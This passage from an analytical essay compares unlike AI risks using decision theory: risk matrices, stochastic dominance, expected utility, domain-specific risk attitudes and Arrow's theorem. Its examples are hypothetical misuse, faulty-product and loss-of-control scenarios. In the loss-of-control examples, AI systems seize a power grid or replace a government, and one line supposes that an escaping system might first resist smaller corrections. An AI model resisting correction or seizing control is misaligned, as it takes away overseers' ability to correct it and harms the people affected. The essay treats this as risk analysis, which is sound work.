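The most important consequence for AI is that a matrix satisfying Cox's axioms can colour a rare catastrophe green. If the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero, every cell in it contains risks with almost no expected harm, so none of those cells can be red. Consistent colouring is stricter. Zero-risk points run along the whole of the lowest likelihood band and the lowest impact band, and the corner where these bands meet is green, so every cell in both bands should be green. If the lowest likelihood band were "below 0.2%", a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths would therefore be green, even though it means 100,000 expected deaths, five times as many as M. Colouring the cell red would also be wrong, because a one-in-a-billion chance of the same catastrophe would then be red too. The only remedy is to divide the lowest band more finely.

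Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The matrices also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Designers often add further errors. According to JPT's *Risk management*, most papers in a review of industry practice coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

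Ratings can also reverse the true order of two risks. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second, but it rates "medium" while the second rates "high".

A matrix can do worse than chance when the likelier risks are the less harmful ones. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide likelihood at 50% and deaths at 500,000, with a maximum of a million deaths. It rates a risk "low" if both values fall in the lower half and "medium" if only one does.

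| Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 350,000 | 140,000 | Low |
| 70% | 50,000 | 35,000 | Medium |
| 5% | 700,000 | 35,000 | Medium |

The matrix gives the lowest rating to the risk with four times the expected deaths of the others. In all three rows, the chance and the death toll, as a share of a million, add up to 75%. Among risks that fit this pattern, every "low" one has more expected deaths than every "medium" one, so the matrix orders all of those pairs wrongly. Ordering them at random would get about half right.

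Eight to Late (2009) observes that this kind of negative correlation is quite common, because many situations mix frequent small harms with rare large ones. M, A and L have the same pattern. Matrices are least reliable in such cases, though this doesn't prove that every matrix would misorder the three.

### How the UK register scales risks

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. It covers 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The likelihood scale has five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before, so each step up the scale multiplies the probability by roughly five.

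The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* scores impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), on a scale that an earlier edition described as logarithmic. The most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy, security and the environment, determine the score. Scoring a risk by its worst dimension makes sense only if a 4 for the economy is as serious as a 4 for human welfare. The scale therefore ranks unlike harms in one order, although it doesn't require multiplying scores.

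The guide measures the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all others over five, because malicious threats can change faster. This makes it harder to compare misuse with accidents. Suppose an attack and an accident have the same constant annual probability, which comes to 4% over two years and about 9.7% over five. The attack would go in the 1–5% band and the accident in the 5–25% band, so the accident would score a point higher although the two are equally likely.

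The top impact level can also hide large differences. If 10,000 deaths are enough for a 5, M, A and L all score 5 for impact, and only likelihood separates them. A would rank first and L last, although L's expected deaths are at least twice A's. Rozell warns about such catch-all top ranks, especially where one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

The register leaves the hardest AI comparisons out of its matrix. The guide classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and the government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. AI affects the matrix through acute events, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The matrix therefore doesn't show whether the government considers loss of control over AI more serious than a flood.

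Labels influence readers even when the order stays the same. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, using imaginary flood risks and the register's likelihood bands. In one experiment, some participants saw the levels labelled 1 to 5 and others saw them labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. All were told that each level was five times the one below. On 18 questions about comparing risks, people with the larger numbers averaged 10.4 correct answers, against 7.6 for people with 1 to 5. Both sets of labels give the levels the same order, but many of the questions were about how much a likelihood or impact had changed, which readers can't work out from order alone.

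### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations and can produce misleading ratings when inexperienced or biased people use them. He still finds them useful because they keep workshops on track, direct attention to the highest-priority risks and prompt discussion, which can be worth more than the rating itself.

This is a reasonable defence of the matrix as a meeting aid, and Cox's mathematics doesn't refute it. A group can learn a lot from arguing about where to place a risk and then ignore the colour. Rough sorting also works where one risk is both likelier and more harmful than another, but that is often not true of two unlike AI risks. There is also only modest evidence that matrices communicate well. In Sutherland and colleagues' other experiment, people who saw a standard matrix showed no statistically significant advantage over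 people who read the same information in a short paragraph.

Rozell would replace qualitative rankings with a simple quantitative model or with openly subjective expert judgement. Another option is to keep the matrix and improve its inputs. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework that builds multi-level warnings from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity. Such a forecast gives a probability for each level of severity instead of a single likelihood and impact, and it permits some comparisons that don't depend on the numbers assigned to the levels.

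### Comparing risks without numbering severity

First-order stochastic dominance can compare risks when people agree on the order of the severity levels but not on their spacing. Risk X dominates risk Y if, for every level, the chance of harm at that level or worse is at least as high under X as under Y. This definition uses only the probabilities and the order of the levels, so renumbering the levels in the same order can't change the result.

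Dominance is also the most that anyone can say without choosing a spacing. Let the levels have labels u₀ < u₁ < u₂ < u₃, where u₀ is no harm. A risk's expected label is

u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) · P(level 1 or worse) + (u₂ − u₁) · P(level 2 or worse) + (u₃ − u₂) · P(level 3)

All the differences in brackets are positive, so if X dominates Y, X's expected label is at least as high as Y's under every increasing labelling. If X doesn't dominate Y, there is some level at which Y has the higher chance of harm that bad or worse. A labelling that puts nearly all the increase at that level gives Y the higher expected label.

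For M, A and L, the table takes 10,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths as the three levels of harm.

| Risk | Chance of at least 10,000 deaths | At least 1 million | At least 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.01% to 1% | 0.01% to 1% | 0.01% to 1% |

No risk dominates another, because A has the highest figure in the first column, M in the second and L in the third. With labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, A's expected label is 0.5 and M's is 0.04. If the label for a million deaths rises from 2 to 100, and the label for 100 million rises above 100, M's expected label becomes 2 and A's remains 0.5.

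Better evidence could settle the order of some pairs. If the chance of L turned out to be 3%, L would dominate M, because 3% is higher than M's figure in every column. L and A would still be unranked. Dominance works well for judging a safeguard that makes every level of harm less likely, since the risk without the safeguard then dominates the risk with it. But it gives only a partial order, which may have many gaps for unlike AI risks. It also needs a single list of severity levels, so someone must first put injuries and losses of privacy in one order.

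### Testing AI Harmonics

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) present a measure of AI harm meant to produce a complete ranking from ordinal information alone. They apply it to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording the kind of harm and the group affected. They rank nine groups by the severity of harm to them, from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9, and describe this order as illustrative.

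Each category of harm has a curve. At height k/9, the curve's horizontal coordinate is the share of the category's annotations that concern groups at rank k or below. The category's score, AIH, is the area under the curve. Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51.

Vei and colleagues say that only the order of the groups matters, and that giving the general public a severity of 10 instead of 9 would change nothing. This is true of their formula, but only because it converts every label back into a rank and then spaces the ranks equally. The area under the curve works out as

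AIH = (mean rank − ½) / 9

AIH is therefore an average of ordinal scores, and an average depends on the spacing between scores. Suppose one category of harm affects only users, who have rank 6. Another affects artists in 40% of cases and the general public in 60%, so its mean rank is 5.8. AIH places the users' category higher, at 0.61 against 0.59. If the general public's label were changed to 10, the second category's mean would be 6.4 and the order of the categories would reverse. AIH fails the relabelling test because the new label leaves the groups in the same order.

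The robustness checks in the paper don't address this problem, because neither varied the distance between severity levels. Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times, and the rankings of harm categories stayed very similar, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. They also deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the highest and lowest categories kept their places.

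Vei and colleagues calculate that larger changes to the order of the nine groups could put the score for political and economic harm anywhere between 0.13 and 0.86. Their own order, with government and the general public at the top, gives it 0.85, almost the maximum. Physical harm could also reach 0.86 under a different order. The finding that political and economic harm is the most urgent therefore depends heavily on an order that the paper offers only as an illustration.

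The measure also leaves out much of what makes a risk serious. Severity depends only on which group is affected, so a death and a minor inconvenience count the same if both happen to users. Because AIH uses shares within each category, doubling the number of incidents in a category does not change its score.

The curves are more informative than the areas under them. If one category's curve lies on or above another's everywhere, its harms stochastically dominate the other's, and the two categories rank the same way however the nine groups are spaced. If the curves cross, the data and the order of the groups are not enough to rank the two categories, and AIH ranks them only by assuming that the groups are equally spaced.

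## Expected harm and a common scale across categories

Suppose an official is sure that L's outcome, 100 million deaths, is worse than M's, a million deaths. To decide whether a 1% chance of L's outcome is more serious than a 2% chance of M's, the official must also judge how bad M's outcome is relative to L's. On a scale where no harm is 0 and L's outcome is 1, the 2% chance of M's outcome has the higher expected score only if that outcome scores more than ½.

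In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring such distances with gambles, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later took up the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. It scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, or 4 on a scale where they score 1 and 5.

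This method assumes that people judge gambles by their expected scores. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose ranking of gambles satisfies certain axioms ranks them as if comparing their expected scores.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Let pX + (1 − p)Z be the gamble that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise. X, Y and Z can be guaranteed outcomes or gambles. As before, ≽ means "at least as serious as".

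| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | ≽ is complete and transitive over all gambles |
| Archimedean condition | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z |
| Independence | For any Z and any p above 0, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z |

The axioms hold if and only if outcomes can be given a score u such that X ≽ Y exactly when X's expected score is at least as high as Y's. Any other score that works equals au + b, where a is positive. The score is therefore a cardinal scale whose unit and zero point can be chosen freely.

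The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely bad outcomes. For M and L, it requires that a small enough chance of L's outcome be less serious than a million certain deaths. Anyone who thinks even the tiniest chance of L's outcome is worse than those deaths rejects the condition and has no exchange rate between the two outcomes.

Independence is a two-way version of the substitution principle, and it is easy to justify. If the gamble leads to Z, it makes no difference whether the alternative was X or Y, and otherwise the person faces X or Y, which they have already ranked. Unlike independence from a common added risk, this condition concerns gambles in which only one of X and Z happens, so the two can't interact and nobody has to add their harms together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can therefore cover deaths and humiliation without the common unit that Pollatsek and Tversky's theory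 needs.

The scale comes from the axioms in three steps:

1. Take outcomes that range from no harm to L's outcome. The weak order, the Archimedean condition and independence together guarantee that each outcome ties with exactly one gamble between these two extremes. Call the chance of L's outcome in that gamble v.
2. By independence, replacing an outcome inside a larger gamble with the gamble it ties with doesn't change how serious the larger gamble is.
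3. Once every outcome has been replaced, only L's outcome and no harm remain. The overall chance of L's outcome is the average of the v values, weighted by probability, and the gamble with the higher chance is the more serious.

So v itself is a score whose expected value ranks every gamble. The third step treats a chance of a chance as a single chance, the probability accounting assumption that failed when Weber and Bottom tested it. The theorem also assumes the probabilities are known, but the chance of L is known only within a range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern read the probabilities as objective chances.

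### An exchange rate from one judgement

An analyst could find an exchange rate between M and L by asking the official what chance of L's outcome, with no harm otherwise, would be as serious as M's outcome for certain. Suppose the answer is 0.2%. If no harm scores 0 and M's outcome scores 1, then 0.002 times the score of L's outcome must equal 1, so L's outcome scores 500. On this official's scale, a 0.1% chance of L's outcome is as serious as a 50% chance of M's outcome.

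That answer also ranks M against L. If M's outcome is as serious as a 0.2% chance of L's outcome, then M, which has a 2% chance of happening, is as serious as a 0.004% chance of L's outcome. The chance of L is at least 0.01%, so L is more serious than M throughout its range, although the two can't be ranked by expected deaths. If the chance of L is 1%, L is 250 times as serious as M on this scale.

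Ranking by expected deaths would put the indifference point at 1%, because 100 million is 100 times a million. The official's answer of 0.2% implies a k of about 1.35 in Fishburn's family of measures for these two outcomes.

The official must be able to compare the certainty of a million deaths with a few-in-a-thousand chance of 100 million deaths, and to say fairly precisely what chance would make the two equally bad. An answer below 0.5% ranks L above M throughout L's range. An answer between 0.5% and 50% makes the order depend on the true chance of L, and one above 50% ranks M above L. An official who can say only "somewhere between 0.1% and 1%" hasn't settled the order. The completeness axiom assumes that everyone has a precise answer.

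Further questions can test whether the answers fit on one scale. Suppose the official also says that A's outcome, 10,000 deaths, ties with a 1% chance of M's outcome. Under the axioms, A's outcome must then tie with a 0.002% chance of L's outcome, since 1% of 0.2% is 0.002%. If the official says 0.01% when asked directly, either at least one answer must change or an axiom does not hold.

The same method works for harms that don't involve deaths. If the official judges a country's permanent loss of self-government, with nobody killed, to be as bad as a 10% chance of M's outcome, the loss scores 0.1. It would be as bad as 100,000 deaths only if the official also scored 100,000 deaths at 0.1, which requires another judgement.

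These scores describe one person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people can rank every gamble the same way even if one finds the options dreadful and the other merely bad. An analyst therefore can't add two officials' scores without a further assumption that makes their units comparable.

The score of 500 also doesn't show why the official chose 0.2%. One official might think 100 million deaths 500 times as bad as a million. Another might think them only 100 times as bad but be especially averse to gambles that could end very badly. Both would answer 0.2%, so both would get the same score under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

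### Swapping equally bad outcomes

Independence matters for unlike harms because it implies that if two outcomes are equally bad when each is certain to happen, replacing one with the other in any gamble leaves the gamble just as serious. Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, call such outcomes interchangeable and model people for whom this property fails.

In their example, a traveller values a holiday in Rome at $3,000, one in New York at $2,950 and one in Barcelona at $2,800. The traveller is neutral about money risks, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900 to them. Yet they prefer an even chance of Rome or Barcelona to New York for certain, because uncertainty about which city to visit bothers them less than uncertainty about money. If each city were interchangeable with its dollar value, they would choose New York. The traveller treats gambles over mountain holidays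 just like gambles over money.

Dillenberger and Lu explain this by sorting outcomes into domains, written D₁, D₂ and so on. Each outcome belongs to exactly one domain. The value of a gamble p is

V(p) = Σᵢ p(Dᵢ) · φᵢ⁻¹( Σₓ qᵢ(x) · φᵢ(u(x)) )

where the inner sum covers the outcomes x in domain Dᵢ. Here u(x) is the value of x for certain, p(Dᵢ) is the total chance of an outcome in Dᵢ, and qᵢ(x) is the chance of x given that the outcome is in Dᵢ. The function φᵢ is increasing and continuous, and its curvature represents the person's attitude to risk in that domain. For each domain, the formula transforms the values with φᵢ, averages them and transforms the average back. This gives the certain value that is as good as the gamble within that domain. The formula then takes an ordinary average across domains. If every φ is a straight line, V is just the expected value of u.

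To reproduce the traveller's preferences, Dillenberger and Lu set u at 0 for $2,800, ¾ for $2,950 and 1 for $3,000. Money and mountain holidays form one domain, with φ₁(t) = t, and cities form another, with φ₂(t) = t⁴. An even gamble between $2,800 and $3,000 is worth ½. An even gamble between Rome and Barcelona is worth the fourth root of ½, about 0.84, which is more than New York's ¾.

Dillenberger and Lu don't discuss AI. The table below applies their numbers to invented AI harms, where u now measures how bad an outcome is. The imaginary official considers the two outcomes in each row equally bad if both are certain to happen.

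| u | Misuse, φ(t) = t | Loss of control, φ(t) = t⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cyberattack closes a city's hospitals for a day | AI agents take over a city's power grid for a day |
| ¾ | An engineered disease kills a million people | AI systems run a country for ten years against its people's will |
| 1 | An engineered disease kills several million people | AI systems permanently replace a country's government |

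An even gamble between the mildest and worst outcomes has a V of ½ for misuse and 0.84 for loss of control. The official therefore ranks the loss-of-control gamble as worse than a certain outcome from the middle row, and the misuse gamble as less bad than that outcome. Because V now measures harm, the function t⁴ represents extra aversion to risk, whereas for the traveller it represented extra tolerance.

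V violates the independence axiom, even in the weak form that economists call the weak axiom of degenerate independence. An even gamble between the worst misuse outcome and the mildest loss-of-control outcome has a V of ½, because V takes the ordinary average of outcomes in different domains. Replacing the worst misuse outcome with the worst loss-of-control outcome raises V to 0.84, even though those two outcomes are equally bad when each is certain.

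The order is still complete and transitive because V gives every gamble a single number. The Archimedean condition also holds because V changes continuously as probabilities change. The official can therefore rank misuse and loss of control together without contradiction, but no von Neumann–Morgenstern score fits the ranking.

An analyst who overlooks this could derive the wrong exchange rate. Suppose the analyst measures each middle-row outcome with gambles between the best and worst outcomes in its own column. The official would rate a million deaths as bad as a 75% chance of the worst misuse outcome. But the official would rate ten years under AI control as bad as only a 32% chance of the worst loss-of-control outcome, because the fourth root of 0.32 is about ¾. The analyst would score the outcomes 0.75 and 0.32 and conclude that the deaths are more than twice as bad, although the official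 considers the two equally bad. Gambles between the worst misuse outcome and the mildest loss-of-control outcome cross domains, so they give both the deaths and the ten years under AI control the correct score of 0.75.

It also matters which domain contains the outcome "nothing happens". Suppose it scores 0 and L's outcome scores 1. If "nothing happens" is outside the loss-of-control domain, a 0.01% chance of L's outcome has a V of 0.0001. If it is inside, V is the fourth root of 0.0001, which is 0.1. An official who thinks of safety as "keeping control" might therefore treat a 0.01% chance of L's outcome as a tenth as bad as its certainty.

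### Finding the domains

Dillenberger and Lu show that an analyst can work out a person's domains from their choices. They call outcomes x and y related if, for every third outcome z, any two equally good gambles over x, y and z remain equally good when both are mixed with z in the same proportion.

Under their identification theorem, two outcomes are related exactly when they belong to the same domain, except in a few special cases. These exceptions involve φ functions made of straight segments, and can't arise if every φ is differentiable and at most one is a straight line, as in the table. The two worst outcomes in the table tie when each is certain, but a 50–50 mix of each with the mildest loss-of-control outcome gives V values of ½ and 0.84, so the two outcomes are in different domains.

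A person's domains may not match the usual categories of AI risk. An official might put permanent rule by AI in the same domain as a permanent dictatorship that criminals establish with AI, and put every recoverable harm in another. Misuse would then be split between the two domains. Dillenberger and Lu suggest using their test to decide whether risk aversion estimated from health insurance can predict investment choices. An analyst would need a similar check before assuming that an official's attitude to cyberattack risks also applies to loss of control.

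Economists have found that people's attitudes to risk vary between settings. Dillenberger and Lu cite Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), who found households more risk averse when choosing deductibles for home insurance than for car insurance. They also cite DeJarnette (2024), who found people considerably more risk averse when allocating Amazon credit than when allocating goods worth the same amount. Dillenberger and Lu caution that this literature typically doesn't separate attitudes to risk from the value people place on outcomes. The studies make their model plausible, but most don't directly test whether equally good outcomes are interchangeable.

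In the table, replacing one outcome of a gamble with an equally bad one raises V from ½ to 0.84. The best argument that equally bad outcomes should be interchangeable is that such a swap makes no possible result of the gamble worse, so it is hard to see how it could make the gamble more serious.

A critic could answer that uncertainty can be harmful in itself. A country that doesn't know whether its people will still govern it in ten years may struggle to plan or make lasting laws. Defenders of independence can include that harm in the description of the outcomes, and the two worst outcomes may then no longer be equally bad. This seems reasonable when the uncertainty causes real damage before the result is known. But if every outcome could be redescribed to include the gamble that led to it, no counterexample to independence would be possible, and judgements about certain outcomes could not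 be used to score risky ones.

### Reducing several kinds of loss to one number

A single AI disaster could cause deaths, financial losses and a loss of self-government at once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would require a separate judgement for every combination of these harms. Two other papers from 2026 on evaluating risks with several dimensions both add assumptions about how the dimensions combine.

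Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, represents each outcome as a list of numbers, one for each dimension, and measures every risk in a chosen unit, such as an equal payment to everyone. He assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, that every risk ranks equal to exactly one amount of this unit, and that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. A risk that stochastically dominates another in a good direction must never rank as worse. Finally, adding the same risk to two others must not change their order.

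Any measure that satisfies these assumptions is an average of simpler ones. Each simple measure uses a set of weights q to turn the several dimensions of a risk X into one random number Z = q · X. It then evaluates Z as

K(Z) = (1/a) · log E(e^(aZ))

where E is an average and a represents attitude to risk. When a is 0, K is the ordinary expected value.

Whitmeyer shows that trade-offs between guaranteed outcomes determine only the average of the weights. In his example, higher numbers are better and the two dimensions have equal weight. One option gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances, and the other guarantees (½, ½). Someone who combines the dimensions first gets ½ either way and is indifferent. Someone who evaluates each dimension separately, with the parameter a at −1, and then averages the results values the gamble at about 0.38. The two people agree on every trade-off between guaranteed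 outcomes but value the gamble differently. Similarly, two officials could agree on how many deaths are as bad as a given loss of self-government when both are certain, and still rank risks of the two differently.

Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, also assume a complete and transitive ranking. They take the dimensions as given, treat each as a range of real numbers, and assume that more of each is always better. Independence must hold within each dimension but can fail across them. Further axioms determine when a person evaluates dimensions together, separately, or one conditional on another.

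The ranking of two risks can depend on whether we combine different harms before or after averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose deaths d and loss of self-government s are each scored from 0 to 1, and their combined harm is d + s + ds, because each makes the other harder to recover from. The first risk has equal chances of causing both harms in full or neither. The second has equal chances of causing only d or only s, in full. Combining the harms first gives an average of 1.5 for the first risk and 1 for the second. Averaging each harm first gives ½ for d and ½ for s under both risks, so both total 1.25. Ke and Zhang provide a framework that includes both methods and use choices to identify which one a person follows. Averaging first seems unsuitable for this example because it ignores the chance that both harms happen together.

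Money fits both sets of assumptions fairly well, because amounts of money can be added and divided, and people can usually agree that losing more is worse.

Deaths also add up, but Whitmeyer's assumptions make the harm of a guaranteed loss proportional to the number of deaths, so losing 100 million lives must be exactly 100 times as bad as losing one million, even if the larger loss would also end a civilisation. The assumption of independence from a common added risk is questionable here too, because it requires two risks to keep the same order even if an unrelated disaster might already have killed most of humanity.

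Lost self-government fits a common scale worst. Under Whitmeyer's assumptions, two such losses count twice as much as one, but a country that has permanently lost self-government can't lose it again. Ke and Zhang don't require losses to add up this way, but they do need self-government to be measured by a single number. An analyst would have to decide whether a country that keeps its elections but loses control of its army is better off than one in the opposite position.

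Dillenberger and Lu's model is a better fit because its outcomes can be of any kind, not just numbers. But all three papers assume that a person can rank every pair of gambles. If an official can't say whether the certainty of a million deaths is worse than a 1% chance of permanent rule by AI, none of these models can supply the answer.

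## Transitivity when several criteria count

An official who can't set an exchange rate between unlike harms could instead rank the risks separately on each feature that makes a risk serious, then judge one risk worse than another if it ranks higher on most of those features. This method needs no common scale because it uses only the order on each feature, but it can produce a cycle in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A.

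### How three sensible rankings form a cycle

Suppose the official ranks M, A and L by three criteria:

- By chance of happening, the order is A, M, L, because A has a 50% chance, M has 2% and L has at most 1%.
- By difficulty of reversal, it is L, A, M. Nobody can correct the systems in L, replacing the faulty software in A would take years, and the attack in M is over within weeks. (Nothing reverses the deaths, so this criterion concerns everything else.)
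- By lack of warning, it is M, L, A. Attackers hide their plans, a system escaping control might first resist smaller corrections, and a faulty product usually attracts complaints.

| Criterion | A or M? | M or L? | L or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | A | M | A |
| Difficulty of reversal | A | L | L |
| Lack of warning | M | M | L |
| Majority | A | M | L |

A ranks above M on most criteria, M ranks above L on most criteria, and L ranks above A on most criteria. Each criterion gives a complete and transitive order, but majority rule combines them into a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, which is best known from voting. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2024) applies it to any concept with several dimensions, such as health or intelligence.

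One response is that the criteria should not count equally. As D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out, fairness requires equal treatment of voters but not of criteria, and some criteria may deserve more weight. But unequal votes don't necessarily remove the cycle. If chance gets three votes and the other two criteria get two each, A still beats M by 5 to 2, M beats L by 5 to 2, and L beats A by 4 to 3. The cycle ends only when one criterion has at least half the votes, and a criterion with more than half decides every pair alone.

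### Cycles in people's choices

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) used experimental evidence and theory to argue that no utility scale, ordinal or cardinal, could even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations, because any such scale requires transitive preferences.

Someone who chooses in a circle once may simply have made a slip. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore asked people the same questions many times. His first experiment used five gambles:

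| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore them and take the bigger prize, but to go by chance or expected value when the chances differed a lot. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times.

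Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five. The first participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Another participant described his method almost exactly as Tversky had predicted. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

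In the second experiment, thirty-six undergraduates chose between pairs of college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students tended to ignore small differences in ability and follow large ones. Each then judged five new applicants whose scores were spaced to suit that student's threshold for ignoring a difference. About 31% of their triples of choices were circular, compared with the 20% that random variation around a transitive order would produce. In interviews afterwards, none realised that their choices had been intransitive.

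The threshold rule behind these cycles is easy to defend when evidence is poor. Suppose an official treats two risks as equally probable if their estimated probabilities are within one percentage point of each other, because the estimates are no more precise than that. The official ranks such pairs of risks by death toll and all other pairs by probability.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens |
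|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 6,000 |
| Y | 3% | 4,000 |
| Z | 4% | 2,000 |

X ranks above Y and Y above Z by deaths, but Z ranks above X by probability.

Neither experiment shows how common cycles are. Tversky selected people and options that were likely to produce them, and said he was not asking whether preferences are transitive in general. When he offered three sets of gambles to another 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles but only 6 did when the chances were further apart.

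Someone whose order is transitive at every moment can also produce cycles in repeated choices if that order changes over time. If a person held the order A, M, L on a third of occasions, L, A, M on another third and M, L, A on the rest, they would choose A over M, M over L and L over A two thirds of the time each. But nobody with a transitive order can choose a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a on the same occasion, so under this explanation the five proportions can add up to no more than 4. For three of Tversky's eight participants they add up to 4.10, 4.25 and 4.25, which suggests genuine cycles. However, each proportion rests on only 20 choices, so excesses this small could be due to chance.

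### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Majority rule is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of turning individual preferences into a collective order could meet a few modest conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden restate his conditions with criteria in place of individual preferences. For a ranking of risks, the conditions are as follows.

| Condition | Requirement |
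|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable criteria | Only the order on each criterion counts, not the size of any difference or how it compares with a difference on another criterion |
| Weak order | The overall ranking is complete and transitive |
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every possible combination of scores |
| Weak Pareto | If X ranks above Y on every criterion, X ranks above Y overall |
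| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of X and Y depends only on the scores of X and Y |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion always gets its way whenever it puts one risk strictly above another |

With a finite number of criteria and at least three risks, no method satisfies all six.

The cycle of A, M and L shows why. Call a group of criteria decisive if it settles the order of any two risks whenever its members agree and all the others disagree. All the criteria together are decisive by weak Pareto. Suppose chance and reversal together are decisive. Both put A above M, so A ≻ M overall. A complete ranking must also order A and L, which leaves two possibilities:

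1. If A ≻ L, chance has prevailed alone, because both other criteria put L above A.
2. If L ≽ A, then transitivity and A ≻ M give L ≻ M. Reversal has then prevailed alone, because both other criteria put M above L.

Either way, a single criterion has overruled the other two on one pair, and it must then decide other pairs too. Suppose chance overrules the others on A and L. Take a case where chance gives the order A, L, M and the other two criteria both put L above A and M. Then A ≻ L because chance prevails, L ≻ M because every criterion agrees, and so A ≻ M by transitivity. The other two criteria could order A and M either way, so by independence A ranks above M whenever chance ranks it higher. Repeating the argument makes chance a dictator over every pair. With more criteria, the same splitting argument shrinks any decisive group until one criterion remains.

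Hedden and Nebel (2024) argue in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that a method should handle every possible set of orders, not only the actual one, because we often don't know the actual orders and want a method that works whatever they turn out to be. This applies to L. If new evidence put its chance at 3%, L would move above M on that criterion, and the majority order would be L, A, M, with no cycle. A regulator that chooses its method before the evidence arrives needs one that works whether or not there is a cycle.

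On an expert panel, several people may judge several criteria. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* (List, 2002) shows that Arrow-type conditions then threaten to make one dimension dominant, even if opinions within each dimension follow an orderly pattern that would normally prevent majority cycles.

### What comparable scales change

Arrow's result no longer follows if differences on one criterion can be compared with differences on another. The official could then score each criterion and add the scores.

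| Criterion | A | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Lack of warning | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| Total with chance counted twice | 24 | 16 | 17 |

The orders on the three criteria are the same as before, but the totals can't form a cycle because they are numbers. The totals depend on the weights, so L comes first if all points count equally, and A comes first if chance counts double. D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe this as avoiding incoherence but introducing vagueness, since infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the remaining conditions. The official counted criteria to avoid exchange rates, but choosing weights requires them, because the official must decide how many points of reversibility are worth a point of chance.

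A method can multiply scores, each raised to some power, without comparing units if each criterion has a true zero and no negative values. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a theorem by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark under which this is the only kind of method that is continuous, satisfies weak Pareto and gives a weak order. Expected deaths and Fishburn's measures belong to this family. Counting deaths in thousands divides every product by the same amount, so the order stays the same. But the theorem does not determine the powers, just as Fishburn's axioms do not determine k.

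### Deaths, money and self-government

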